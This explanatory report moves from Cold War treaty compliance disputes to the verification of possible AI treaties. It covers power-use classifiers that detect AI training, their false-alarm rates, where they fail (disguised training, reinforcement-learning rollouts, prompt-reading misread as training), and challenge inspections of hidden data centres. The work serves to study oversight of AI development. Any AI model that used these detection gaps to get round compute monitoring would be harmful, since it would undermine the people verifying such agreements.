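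Muskie pointed out another drawback, that the public tends to believe a specific charge when it hears only a general assurance in reply. Leaks made this worse. Before a special session in early 1975, American newspapers reported supposed Soviet violations that the commission was about to discuss, and the Soviet side complained.

Asking some questions properly would also have revealed intelligence secrets. In 1985 the United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting telemetry, the data that a missile radios back during a test. The Soviet side asked which channels the Americans needed to verify SALT II. Washington would not say, because naming them would have shown Moscow what American intelligence could pick up and what it was missing. Graybeal had expected this difficulty in 1979.

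### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help guide a missile defence as well as give warning, and because large radars take years to build, restricting them was meant to prevent either side from building such a defence quickly. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

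The United States asked for a special session of the commission that year. Moscow refused, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting*. The Soviets said the radar would track objects in space. The answer was clever because the treaty exempted large radars built for that purpose, and the United States had relied partly on the same purpose to explain its radar on Shemya. Satellites could show where a radar stood and which way it faced, but not what it was for. American analysts thought the Soviet account was implausible given the radar's site and direction.

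In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualification. By then the commission was making no progress. The Soviet side maintained that nobody could judge the radar before it was switched on, and that dismantling it was "out of the question". Under its proposed instructions for the autumn of 1985, the American delegation would repeat the President's finding, demand dismantlement and avoid detailed technical discussion of space tracking. It would not renew an earlier offer of talks between experts. This was a reasonable response to an answer that nobody in Washington believed, but it left the two sides with nothing to discuss.

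That October, Moscow offered to stop construction if the United States gave up modernising its radars in Greenland and Britain. Washington refused, saying its own radars were legal. In 1987 the Soviet Union let three American congressmen walk through the unfinished building and then suspended work on it.

The first private concession on record came at a lunch in Geneva on 24 August 1988, during a review of the treaty. American messages reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* describe the conversation. Viktor Karpov, who had been the first Soviet deputy commissioner, told William Burns, head of the American arms control agency, that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to restrict the radar's beam so that it could track only objects in space, and to let Americans inspect the result. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said the Soviet Union might have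 to destroy the radar.

Over the next week Karpov suggested other solutions, including running the radar as a joint Soviet–American space-tracking station. He said a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it, and asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way. The Americans rejected every partial solution, because a finished radar with a restricted beam would still remove the years of warning the rule was meant to provide. The review ended without a joint statement.

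In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month he told the Soviet parliament that it had been an open violation of the treaty. Soviet officials later explained that the military had chosen the site because building in the far north would have cost much more. If so, the United States was right about the violation but probably wrong to suspect that the radar was part of a nationwide missile defence.

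The earlier cases had gone better for three reasons. Both governments had questions to raise, so answering them was not humiliating. The answers could be checked, as when satellites showed what happened to the silos. And neither government had accused the other in public, so either could change its conduct without appearing to admit a violation. The Soviet Union still had complaints of its own in the 1980s, but its answer about Krasnoyarsk could not be checked from space, and by January 1984 the United States had made its accusation public.

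The last of these reasons is the least certain. Moscow refused the special session before the formal accusation, and it had already spent a great deal on the radar, whereas it could easily give up a net or a tracking test. Still, Karpov's request that the Americans not gloat suggests that public embarrassment mattered to the Soviet side. The concession came after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy on much else, so American firmness may not have caused it.

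### Commissions with inspectors behind them

Later nuclear treaties kept a private commission and added inspections, which made answers easier to check. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, had a Special Verification Commission. The START treaty of 1991 had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, signed in 2010, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. These bodies spent much of their time on practical problems that inspectors faced.

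New START's commission also handled doubts from both sides. Russia, for example, complained that it could not confirm the United States had permanently converted some bombers and submarine launchers so that they no longer counted under the treaty. The two countries disagreed about this for years while inspections and data exchanges continued.

The INF commission did less well with a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States raised its concerns privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014, but the commission did not meet until November 2016, its first session in 13 years. Russia denied for years having the kind of missile the Americans described. After Washington named the missile in 2017, Russia acknowledged it but said its range was legal. Russia also made counter-charges, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.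 The treaty's routine inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side had an agreed way to check the other's answer.

The treaties these commissions served are no longer in force. The Standing Consultative Commission lapsed when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and START expired in 2009. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew over Russia's 9M729 missile. New START's commission last met in October 2021. Russia called off the session planned for November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

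### Cuba's charge of an insect attack

The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing commission, but its members can call a consultative meeting. Cuba was the first to do so, in 1997. On 21 October 1996 the crew of a Cuban airliner had seen an American crop-spraying aircraft release a mist over the province of Matanzas. The State Department owned the aircraft, which was on an authorised flight across Cuba. In December farmers there found their potatoes infested with *Thrips palmi*, a small crop-destroying insect not previously known in Cuba.

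Cuba first asked for an explanation privately, through diplomatic channels. The United States replied in February 1997 that the pilot had released smoke to make his aircraft visible to the airliner. Cuba did not accept this and took a public charge of biological attack to the United Nations that spring.

The members met in Geneva in August under a British chairman, Ian Soutar. They heard both sides and then sent in written comments. Most of the dozen governments that commented saw no link between the flight and the insects, which had been spreading through the Caribbean for about ten years. In December Soutar reported that the members could not reach a definitive conclusion because of the technical complexity of the subject and the time that had passed.

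The innocent explanation was much more likely, because an insect that is already on neighbouring islands can reach Cuba on the wind or in a shipment of vegetables. But nobody had sampled the mist, so the meeting could not test either account. Cuba got a hearing, the United States avoided a finding against it, and both could claim to have been right. Russia called the second such meeting in 2022, over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and it also ended without agreement.

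### Requests and abuse under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives a government several ways to pursue doubts about another member's compliance. It can ask that member directly for clarification, and the member must answer within ten days. It can also ask through the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, which may have experts look into the matter. Finally, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other country's territory. The convention encourages members to seek clarification before demanding an inspection but does not require it.

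In October 2021, 45 countries used the ten-day procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The deadline ensured that Russia replied within days, but the reply consisted largely of questions for the Western governments involved. Those governments had publicly blamed Russia a year earlier and imposed sanctions, so a frank answer would have amounted to a confession.

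Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or at least 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Eleven abstentions are therefore enough to let an inspection proceed, whereas under the nuclear test-ban treaty an abstention counts against one. The drafters of the chemical weapons treaty accepted more unnecessary inspections in return for fewer missed violations.

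The inspected state can protect itself by covering sensitive equipment, logging off computers and negotiating which rooms the inspectors enter, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to answer the concern by other means. After the inspection, the Council considers whether the requesting government abused its right to ask. If so, the Council must examine whether that government should pay some of the costs.

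The penalty is for abuse, which does not include a request made in good faith that turns out to be wrong. Fining governments for every inspection that found nothing would discourage the requests that clear innocent states. It is unknown whether the Council could apply the penalty fairly, because no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even in cases where several had made public accusations.

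## Telling AI training from other computing by power use: measured error rates

No treaty limits AI training, but in 2026 researchers measured how often one way of monitoring such a limit would raise false alarms. They tested workload classifiers, programs that use power use or other physical readings to identify what kind of computing a chip is doing. In most of the arms control cases, governments argued over a single tremor or ship. A classifier monitoring a large data centre would make tens of millions of judgements a day, so even a small false-alarm probability (α) would produce frequent false alarms.

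An agreement might limit training but allow people to use the resulting models, because developers make more capable systems mainly by training them, while most use is ordinary business. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a proposal to restrict or prohibit training above a set amount of computation while allowing inference, which means running a finished model. The same chips can do both, so a monitor cannot tell whether the owner is keeping the agreement just by counting the chips in a building.

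### How training shows up in power use

Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how to change the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The optimizer update then makes those changes. During the update, the chip mostly waits for data to move in and out of memory, so its current is quieter than in the other two phases.

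Inference has only the forward pass. Calculation speed limits the chip when it reads a user's prompt (prefill), and the speed of fetching data from memory limits it when it writes the answer (decode). Prefill looks more like training than decode does. Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 ways of running inference, and in 101 of them the ratio of calculation to memory traffic was in the same range as in training. A classifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time as well as their average level.

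In a large training run, many chips compute at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this makes the whole building's power use rise and fall about once a second. Inference servers add and drop requests at every step, so their power use fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

### Two experiments

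Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings that NVIDIA builds into its GPUs, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 chip-hours, on nine chip models ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200. The runs comprised 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Of the training runs, 421 included some deliberate disguise, which lowers the detection rate.

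Their classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees whose combined result serves as the probability that a chip is training. They tested it on runs it had not learned from, in windows of 30 seconds. It was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. (A flag here means that the classifier has labelled one window from one chip as training.)

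These readings reach the monitor through software that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that extra hardware protects the readings from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of one H200, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, and sampling the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, of which 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI computing. The AI recordings covered 17 families of language models.

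Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier sorted the recordings into the three classes with 97% accuracy on model families it had not seen before. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256, so a much slower sensor would do almost as well.

An accuracy of 97% means that about 28 of 930 recordings were labelled wrongly. The false-alarm rate α could be anywhere from zero, if none of these were permitted recordings labelled as training, to about 7%, if all of them were.

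The appendix gives a more direct measurement, though only for one part of the system. Gargiulo and Kulp added a second rule to detect the brief quiet spell of an optimizer update in recordings the classifier has labelled as inference. They set the rule's threshold just high enough that it wrongly relabelled none of the 420 permitted recordings, so it could not add false alarms on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule raised α by 0.6, 2.5 and 1.4 percentage points for three versions of the classifier. These figures are rough, since 2.5 points is only about ten recordings in 420. At 10,000 chips, an increase of that size would mean 250 more false flags every five seconds.

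### Ten thousand chips

Suppose a monitor installs Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on 10,000 chips, all doing permitted work, and judges each chip every 30 seconds. With an α of 3.06%, it should expect about 306 false flags in each window. A day has 2,880 such windows, which makes some 880,000 false flags a day. (Rahman and Tajdari started a new window every 15 seconds, and doing the same here would double the number.)

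Suppose that 10 of 10,000 chips are training. In each window, the classifier flags nearly all 10, but it also flags about 306 of the other 9,990, so about 3% of its flags are correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4% of the same classifier's flags were correct because training made up a little over half of the windows.

But an agreement on large training runs has little reason to care about 10 chips. The monitor can ignore single flags and raise an alarm only when the flagged share of the whole site exceeds a set level. If the errors on different chips are independent, the number of false flags per window averages 306, with a standard deviation of

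√(10,000 × 0.0306 × 0.9694) ≈ 17

An alarm threshold of 400 flags, or 4% of the chips, is more than five standard deviations above the average. A site doing only permitted work would cross it about once in ten years. This threshold would miss training on 10 chips, but it would have an even chance of catching training on 100 chips in any one window and a 96% chance of catching it on 130.

### One lawful job misread on every chip

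The calculation assumes that errors on different chips are independent, but a data centre often runs the same program on thousands of chips. If ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two chips, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 9,999ρ). A correlation of 1% raises it from 17 to about 173. The threshold of 400 is then only half a standard deviation above the average, so an innocent site would often cross it.

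The average α of 3.06% does not show how strongly the errors are correlated. The classifier may misread every permitted run about 3% of the time, or it may always misread about 16 of the 537 permitted runs and never misread the rest. Rahman and Tajdari's tests of different window lengths suggest the second pattern. Random errors should largely cancel out in a longer reading, but accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows and never rose above 99% with windows of up to 120 seconds. Much of the error therefore probably comes from whole runs that look like the wrong kind of work.

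In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by another H200 while it processed prompts for a small language model, then ran several detectors on the recording, including two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifier.

| Detector | Share of prompt-reading windows flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Published classifier, trained on ordinary recordings | 2.4% |
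| Published classifier, also trained on disguised training | 100% |
| Kimpson's classifier, trained on recordings that followed the published design | 100% |
| Kimpson's classifier, with this prompt-reading among its examples | 4% |

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings were also of prompt-reading, though with much larger models, so their classifier had been trained on lawful work of this general kind. Their training on disguised runs, meant to reduce missed violations, may have made the classifier flag more lawful work as suspicious. The 100% error rate shows that a classifier with a good average can be wrong about one lawful job every time. It is not an estimate of how often classifiers will misclassify prompt-reading in general, because the table covers a single run of about 14 minutes, with one model on one chip, and Kimpson's equipment differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's.

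Some providers reserve a pool of servers for prompt-reading. If a site used 2,000 of its 10,000 chips for this and the classifier misread all of them, it would flag about 2,245 chips in every window, more than five times the threshold. Waiting for more windows would not help, because the classifier would misread the same chips again. The monitor could raise the threshold to 2,400, but on a day without prompt-reading it would then miss training on 2,000 chips. Adding sensors of the same type would not help either, just as adding seismometers did not correct the bias in estimates of Soviet nuclear tests.

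### Learning only the permitted work

Kimpson's own detector uses no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, the monitor records that work in advance, and the detector flags anything that looks different. In a test on a later day, it flagged 0.6% of the time windows in which the chip was generating answers and 0.1% of those in which it was idle.

To filter out isolated errors, Kimpson raised an alarm only when the detector flagged three out of five consecutive windows. This gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips behaved the same way, the site would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, down from 880,000 but still far too many for inspectors to follow up one by one.

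The chip was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours and spent only 28 minutes generating answers. That period produced no false alarms, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate as high as six an hour. The test day included no prompt-reading.

The detector also depends on a complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the recording, the detector flagged every window of prompt-reading. When the recording covered only answer-writing, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. He points out that an inspector would at least notice such a failure. But a provider that serves many models to many customers would have to declare and record far more kinds of work than he did, and he did not test how that burden would grow.

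An alarm from this detector shows only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. Ordinary non-AI computing set off the detector almost continuously when the operator had not declared it. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and the two studies with current probes used one. Kimpson and colleagues studied a meter on an entire data centre, but only in simulation. When the operator didn't try to hide training, their detector caught at least 96% of training runs using five minutes of data, with the false-alarm rate (α) set at 1%.

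Testing every five-minute window at an α of 1% would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. To avoid these, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from many windows. For each window they calculated p, the share of training-free windows that look at least as much like training as that window does, and converted it into a score of 1/(2√p). They multiplied the scores and raised an alarm when the product exceeded 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without training, this method produced three false alarms.

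The method assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. If a lawful job keeps p at 1%, each window multiplies the product by five, and the alarm goes off after 25 minutes. Kimpson and colleagues list several lawful jobs that might have a training-like rhythm, including testing finished models in bulk and running servers that only read prompts.

They also found that a single chip's power controller makes the chip's power oscillate slowly. This should matter less at a large site because the controllers do not act in step. The swings of 10,000 independent controllers add up to only about 100 times the swing of one, while training makes the power of all 10,000 chips rise and fall together.

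No one knows how well the simulation matches a real site. Its model of training comes from published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real data. Companies keep measurements of whole data centres private.

Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight of their nine chip models and tested it on the ninth. Its accuracy was between 99.8% and 100%, but it had probably seen many of the same programs on the other chips. When they instead withheld one program at a time, using only undisguised work, accuracy averaged 97.6%. Unfamiliar software therefore seems to cause more errors than unfamiliar hardware, at least among NVIDIA chips made since 2020. Rahman and Tajdari did not test chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon.

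Real data centres serve many users at once and prepare large amounts of data, but Rahman and Tajdari included neither kind of work. They also list no reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. A chip producing those answers does much the same computing as one serving customers, so a classifier might miss part of a real training run.

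An agreement might also allow small training runs. A classifier that flags one has identified the work correctly, but the operator has done nothing wrong. The monitor also needs to know a run's size to tell whether it is permitted.

None of the four studies tested what happens when a sensor breaks or slowly loses its calibration. Kimpson's results suggest the problem could be serious. At the same threshold, his detector flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. On 10,000 idle chips, that change would raise the number of flags from 10 to 900. When he trained the detector on about four minutes of answer-writing from a single day, it flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

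His recording equipment may have contributed, since it had no filter against high-frequency noise. When the chip was idle, that noise could be up to 13 times as strong as the real signal. He says a different recorder might give different results. If every chip at a site had the same type of sensor, one design fault or software update could change all the readings at once and cause a site-wide false alarm.

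A trial period would reveal some of these problems. The online proposal *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing for typical false alarms and their causes before an agreement takes effect, because the agreement would soon collapse if the monitor treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. The trial would have to include the site's ordinary lawful work as well as examples of training, since a classifier can pass every test of detecting training and still misclassify prompt-reading as training.

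### Regulators and cloud providers

Because the classifier gives a probability, its user can choose the threshold without retraining it. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set a low threshold and accept more false alarms. A cloud provider would set a higher one to avoid accusing innocent paying customers.

Under the rule in the first section, a regulator that considers a missed training run nine times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability of training reaches 10%, and a provider with the opposite priorities should wait until it reaches 90%.

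Neither the regulator nor the provider can read the probability of training directly from the classifier's scores, because those scores reflect data in which about half of the windows were training. At a site where one chip in 1,000 is training, a score of 90% corresponds to a real probability of less than 1%. The regulator would need a score of about 99.2% to reach a real probability of 10%. The provider would need about 99.99% to reach a real probability of 90%, and 117 chip-hours of recordings are too few to show whether the classifier's scores are accurate at that level. Both would therefore need further evidence before accusing anyone.

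## Finding undeclared AI data centres, and what an agreement would do with an alarm

A workload classifier can monitor only the chips it is attached to. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would do better to use a site unknown to the monitors, so the monitors would have to look for such sites from outside.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute wants governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also requires anyone whose chips together exceed the power of 16 H100s (NVIDIA data-centre chips, about $500,000 for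 16 in 2025) to keep them in declared facilities. An undeclared data centre full of AI chips would therefore breach the treaty whatever it was computing.

### Outside signs and their innocent causes

| Sign | What monitors would look for | Innocent causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid load | A large, steady demand for electricity | Aluminium smelters, desalination plants, cryptocurrency mines, ordinary data centres |
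| Heat | Cooling towers or chillers, warm roofs in infrared images | Factories, hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| Construction | Substations, transmission lines, guarded building sites | Factories, ordinary data centres, military works |
| Sales records | Chips sold to a buyer with no declared site | Resale, storage, breakage, clerical errors |
| Informants | Reports from technicians, suppliers or researchers | Honest mistakes, grudges, hope of a reward |

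Whether these signs stand out depends mainly on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts (MW), so 100,000 would need roughly 100 MW. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of them on such a small building is unusual.

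At 1,000 chips the cooling towers give way to air-cooled chillers, which also sit on hospitals and hotels. About 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, or 30,000 in every million. At 100 chips the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. (That leaves open how many hospitals and factories the program would flag.)

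Some innocent causes of an alarm are easy to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that anyone can verify the results of cryptocurrency mining quickly and with near-certainty. A mine's operator could clear it by showing enough output to account for its electricity use. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, in case someone has converted one into a data centre. Military works are harder to check, because an army has reasons unrelated to AI for refusing entry.

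Informants can report sites that satellites cannot detect, but Baker and colleagues warn that financial rewards may encourage false allegations. They suggest paying informants only after an allegation is independently confirmed. This would remove the financial motive for inventing a story like Curveball's, but not other motives.

### Twenty-five suspects

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. If monitors screened 500 lawful data centres for undeclared AI chips with a false-alarm probability (α) of 5%, they should expect to flag 25 of them. If there were also one hidden site, and the screening had a 90% chance of flagging it, each flagged site would have about a 3.5% chance of being the hidden one.

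Inspectors could handle twenty-five suspects if they can visit them. Once inside a building, they can tell immediately whether it is a data centre, and AI chips look different from other computer hardware. But Scher and colleagues limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. If half of the 500 sites were in one country, a single round of screening would produce 12 or 13 suspects there, and inspecting them would use up most of the year's quota.

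Repeated screening could add many false alarms or hardly any, depending on whether the same sites trigger them each time. If the errors were independent between rounds, four rounds a year would flag about 46 of those 250 sites at least once. If the same smelters and hospitals set off the alarm every time, one visit to each would confirm the innocent cause, and the monitors could take them off the list. False alarms with lasting causes are therefore less of a problem here than for a workload classifier, because a building changes its use less often than a chip does.

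### Chips without a known owner

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. A developer can spread training over many small sites, but only a few companies make the chips.

The records are far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

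The missing chips reflect a gap in the records and are not evidence of a breach. No agreement has ever required owners to register their chips, so millions would be missing from public records even if nobody were hiding anything. The count also depends on estimates of production, and a 5% error in the total would add or remove a million chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The owners of those chips are evading American export controls, so they would keep them secret even if they used them only to run chatbots.

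Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the missing chips, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Any actual hidden cluster must be much smaller, because a million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt. Chips with known owners could also be in a hidden cluster, since Epoch has located the buildings that house only 15% of the total.

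A missing chip would be stronger evidence of a violation once an agreement was in force. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would have 120 days to register every large cluster, with serial numbers where available, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would announce transfers 14 days in advance, and a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. Chips can be counted exactly, unlike plutonium in a reprocessing plant, but a register of 20 million chips that was 99.9% correct would still contain 20,000 wrong entries, enough on paper to fill two sites of 10,000. Inspectors would therefore have to look for patterns, because 10,000 chips missing from one warehouse would deserve an alarm, while 20,000 errors scattered among thousands of owners probably would not.

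### Who decides that an alarm is serious

Scher and colleagues allow a challenge inspection on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the dangers of superhuman AI, does the same. Neither defines "credible" as a probability, so the voting rule in effect sets the threshold for an inspection.

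| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Vote needed for an inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Who sees data on declared training | The United States and China see everything | The agency, which informs all parties if it finds a violation |
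| Time to answer a question | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain | The same |
| Access once the council has called an inspection | Within 24 hours | The same |

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object. Their draft instead requires every council member to agree, so China could block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one in the United States, unless the council's rules exclude an accused member from the vote. The two countries most able to train a forbidden model would then be the hardest to inspect. A majority vote would remove the veto, but elected members might vote with their allies rather than on the evidence.

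The drafts also differ on who can check an accusation. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China all the monitoring data, unfiltered, because they expect both to insist on doing their own analysis. Each could then check the other's claims, but a smaller country under suspicion would depend on what the council chose to show it. In both drafts, a government that raises a doubt must notify the accused state of its "concern", but the dispute procedure does not require it to share its evidence. In 1993, China could not easily rebut a charge about the Yinhe's cargo because it had not seen the evidence behind it.

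### Five days to answer and one day to train

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues propose five because AI moves quickly, and they say that even five may be too long. The delay matters more when a site has more chips. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations, and more chips would get there proportionally faster if they worked together without loss.

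| H100s at the site | Time to reach the limit | Visibility from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | About 4 months | No distinctive sign |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Resembles a hospital or office |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Usually detectable |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Hard to hide |

A site large enough for satellites to find reliably could therefore cross the limit before the accused government had acknowledged the question. The five-day procedure could stop a site that was slow enough, but such a site would probably never raise an alarm from outside.

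This matters less if crossing the limit is not itself dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave a margin by setting the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous. A run that takes three months on a very large cluster would advance by only about 6% in five days, so the other side would have time to wait for an explanation. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and a government that fears the worst will find any delay intolerable. The articles on inspections and disputes also set no deadline for the council's decision, which could take longer than the explanation and the journey to the site combined.

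If monitors at a declared site cannot get enough assurance about what chips are doing, both drafts require the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. This gains time. An innocent operator loses some business, but the loss is limited and everyone can resume where they stopped. At the rental price of $2 per chip per hour that Baker and colleagues use in a calculation, five days without 10,000 chips would cost about $2.4 million.

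Inspectors cannot switch off a site they have only just found. During the 24 hours before they enter, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. That should prevent anyone from removing thousands of chips unseen, but the operator could still delete the records of what the chips had been doing. An inspection could therefore prove that a site was undeclared without showing whether anyone had trained a forbidden model there.

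### When a state acts on its own

Both drafts also allow "protective actions". If there is "credible evidence" that a state is developing superhuman AI in breach of the agreement, or is about to, another party may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Such action should be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Because training runs can cross the limit in a day, a worried government could apply this exception to almost any case.

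Under the rule from the first section, a government that considers a missed violation 99 times as bad as a wrongful attack should attack once the probability of a violation reaches 1%. Someone who believes that superhuman AI would kill everyone might well choose a higher ratio. Each suspect from the screening example already has a probability of about 3.5%, so by this reasoning the government should attack all of them, and at least 25 of the 26 attacks it might carry out would hit innocent sites. The calculation leaves out the option of inspecting first. An inspection takes a few days and removes nearly all the doubt, so a government should attack without one only if those few days would be decisive.

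Scher and colleagues defend writing these powers down. They argue that states would claim a right of self-defence anyway, and that a clear threat deters better than a vague one. Explicit rules can also include restraints, such as a ban on occupying territory and a requirement that the attacker state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop.

These rules would do little for a wrongly accused state. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the council reviews each attack afterwards. If it finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it may reprimand the attacker, call for sanctions or require it to give up chips. But the attacker's evidence only has to be credible, so an attack on a smelter mistaken for a data centre could satisfy the draft if the intelligence had looked good at the time. The other parties promise not to retaliate against attacks that meet the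 draft's conditions. An attacker that sits on the council may also be able to block a finding against itself if the council decides by consensus.

The articles on inspections, disputes and protective actions provide no compensation, though Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could pay owners who hand in their chips voluntarily. A country outside the agreement is even worse off, because the draft exposes it to attack but gives only parties the right to complain of misuse.

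### Several layers of evidence, or a joint panel

Baker and colleagues focus on improving the evidence, and propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images and inspections of suspected sites are only supplements, because a determined state could evade them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon, but many of the technical layers still need years of research.

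With six layers, someone has to decide how many must raise an alarm before the parties act. The table assumes that each layer has an α of 5% and a 50% chance of detection, and that the layers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of accusing an innocent state | Chance of catching a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one layer is enough | 26% | 98% |
| At least two layers | 3.3% | 89% |
| At least three layers | 0.2% | 66% |

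Requiring a second layer to agree removes most of the false alarms and lowers the chance of detection by only nine percentage points. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some layers share weaknesses. For example, a rumour among data-centre staff could reach a whistleblower programme, an interviewer and an intelligence agency, and look like three separate reports.

Baker and colleagues propose analysing the sensitive data on computers that both sides have secured, so that a government could learn whether a declaration was accurate without seeing the other side's model. If a verification device could also shut chips down, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use, which would make a hasty reaction to a false alarm less likely. Intelligence reports remain a problem because other countries can rarely check them.

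If a state refuses to cooperate, an agreement could presume that the state has broken the rules on AI, or it could treat the refusal as a separate, procedural breach. The second option is safer because it gives states a reason to cooperate without repeating the mistake made over Iraq of treating obstruction as evidence of guilt.

Daley proposes a panel that both governments trust. This would address a weakness of the CIA's outside review of the 1997 Kara Sea event, which was that Russia had no part in the review. If the accused state had helped choose the experts, both it and its accuser would find it harder to dismiss a finding they disliked. The panel could judge how likely a violation was, but the governments would still have to tell it how they weigh a false accusation against a missed violation. The panel would also need a deadline of days and access to the original data. Governments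 that guard their intelligence sources may refuse to share that data, and a panel that sees only summaries could do little more than repeat the accuser's view.

### The American–Chinese channel

Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their agreement today. Existing arrangements are much more modest. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

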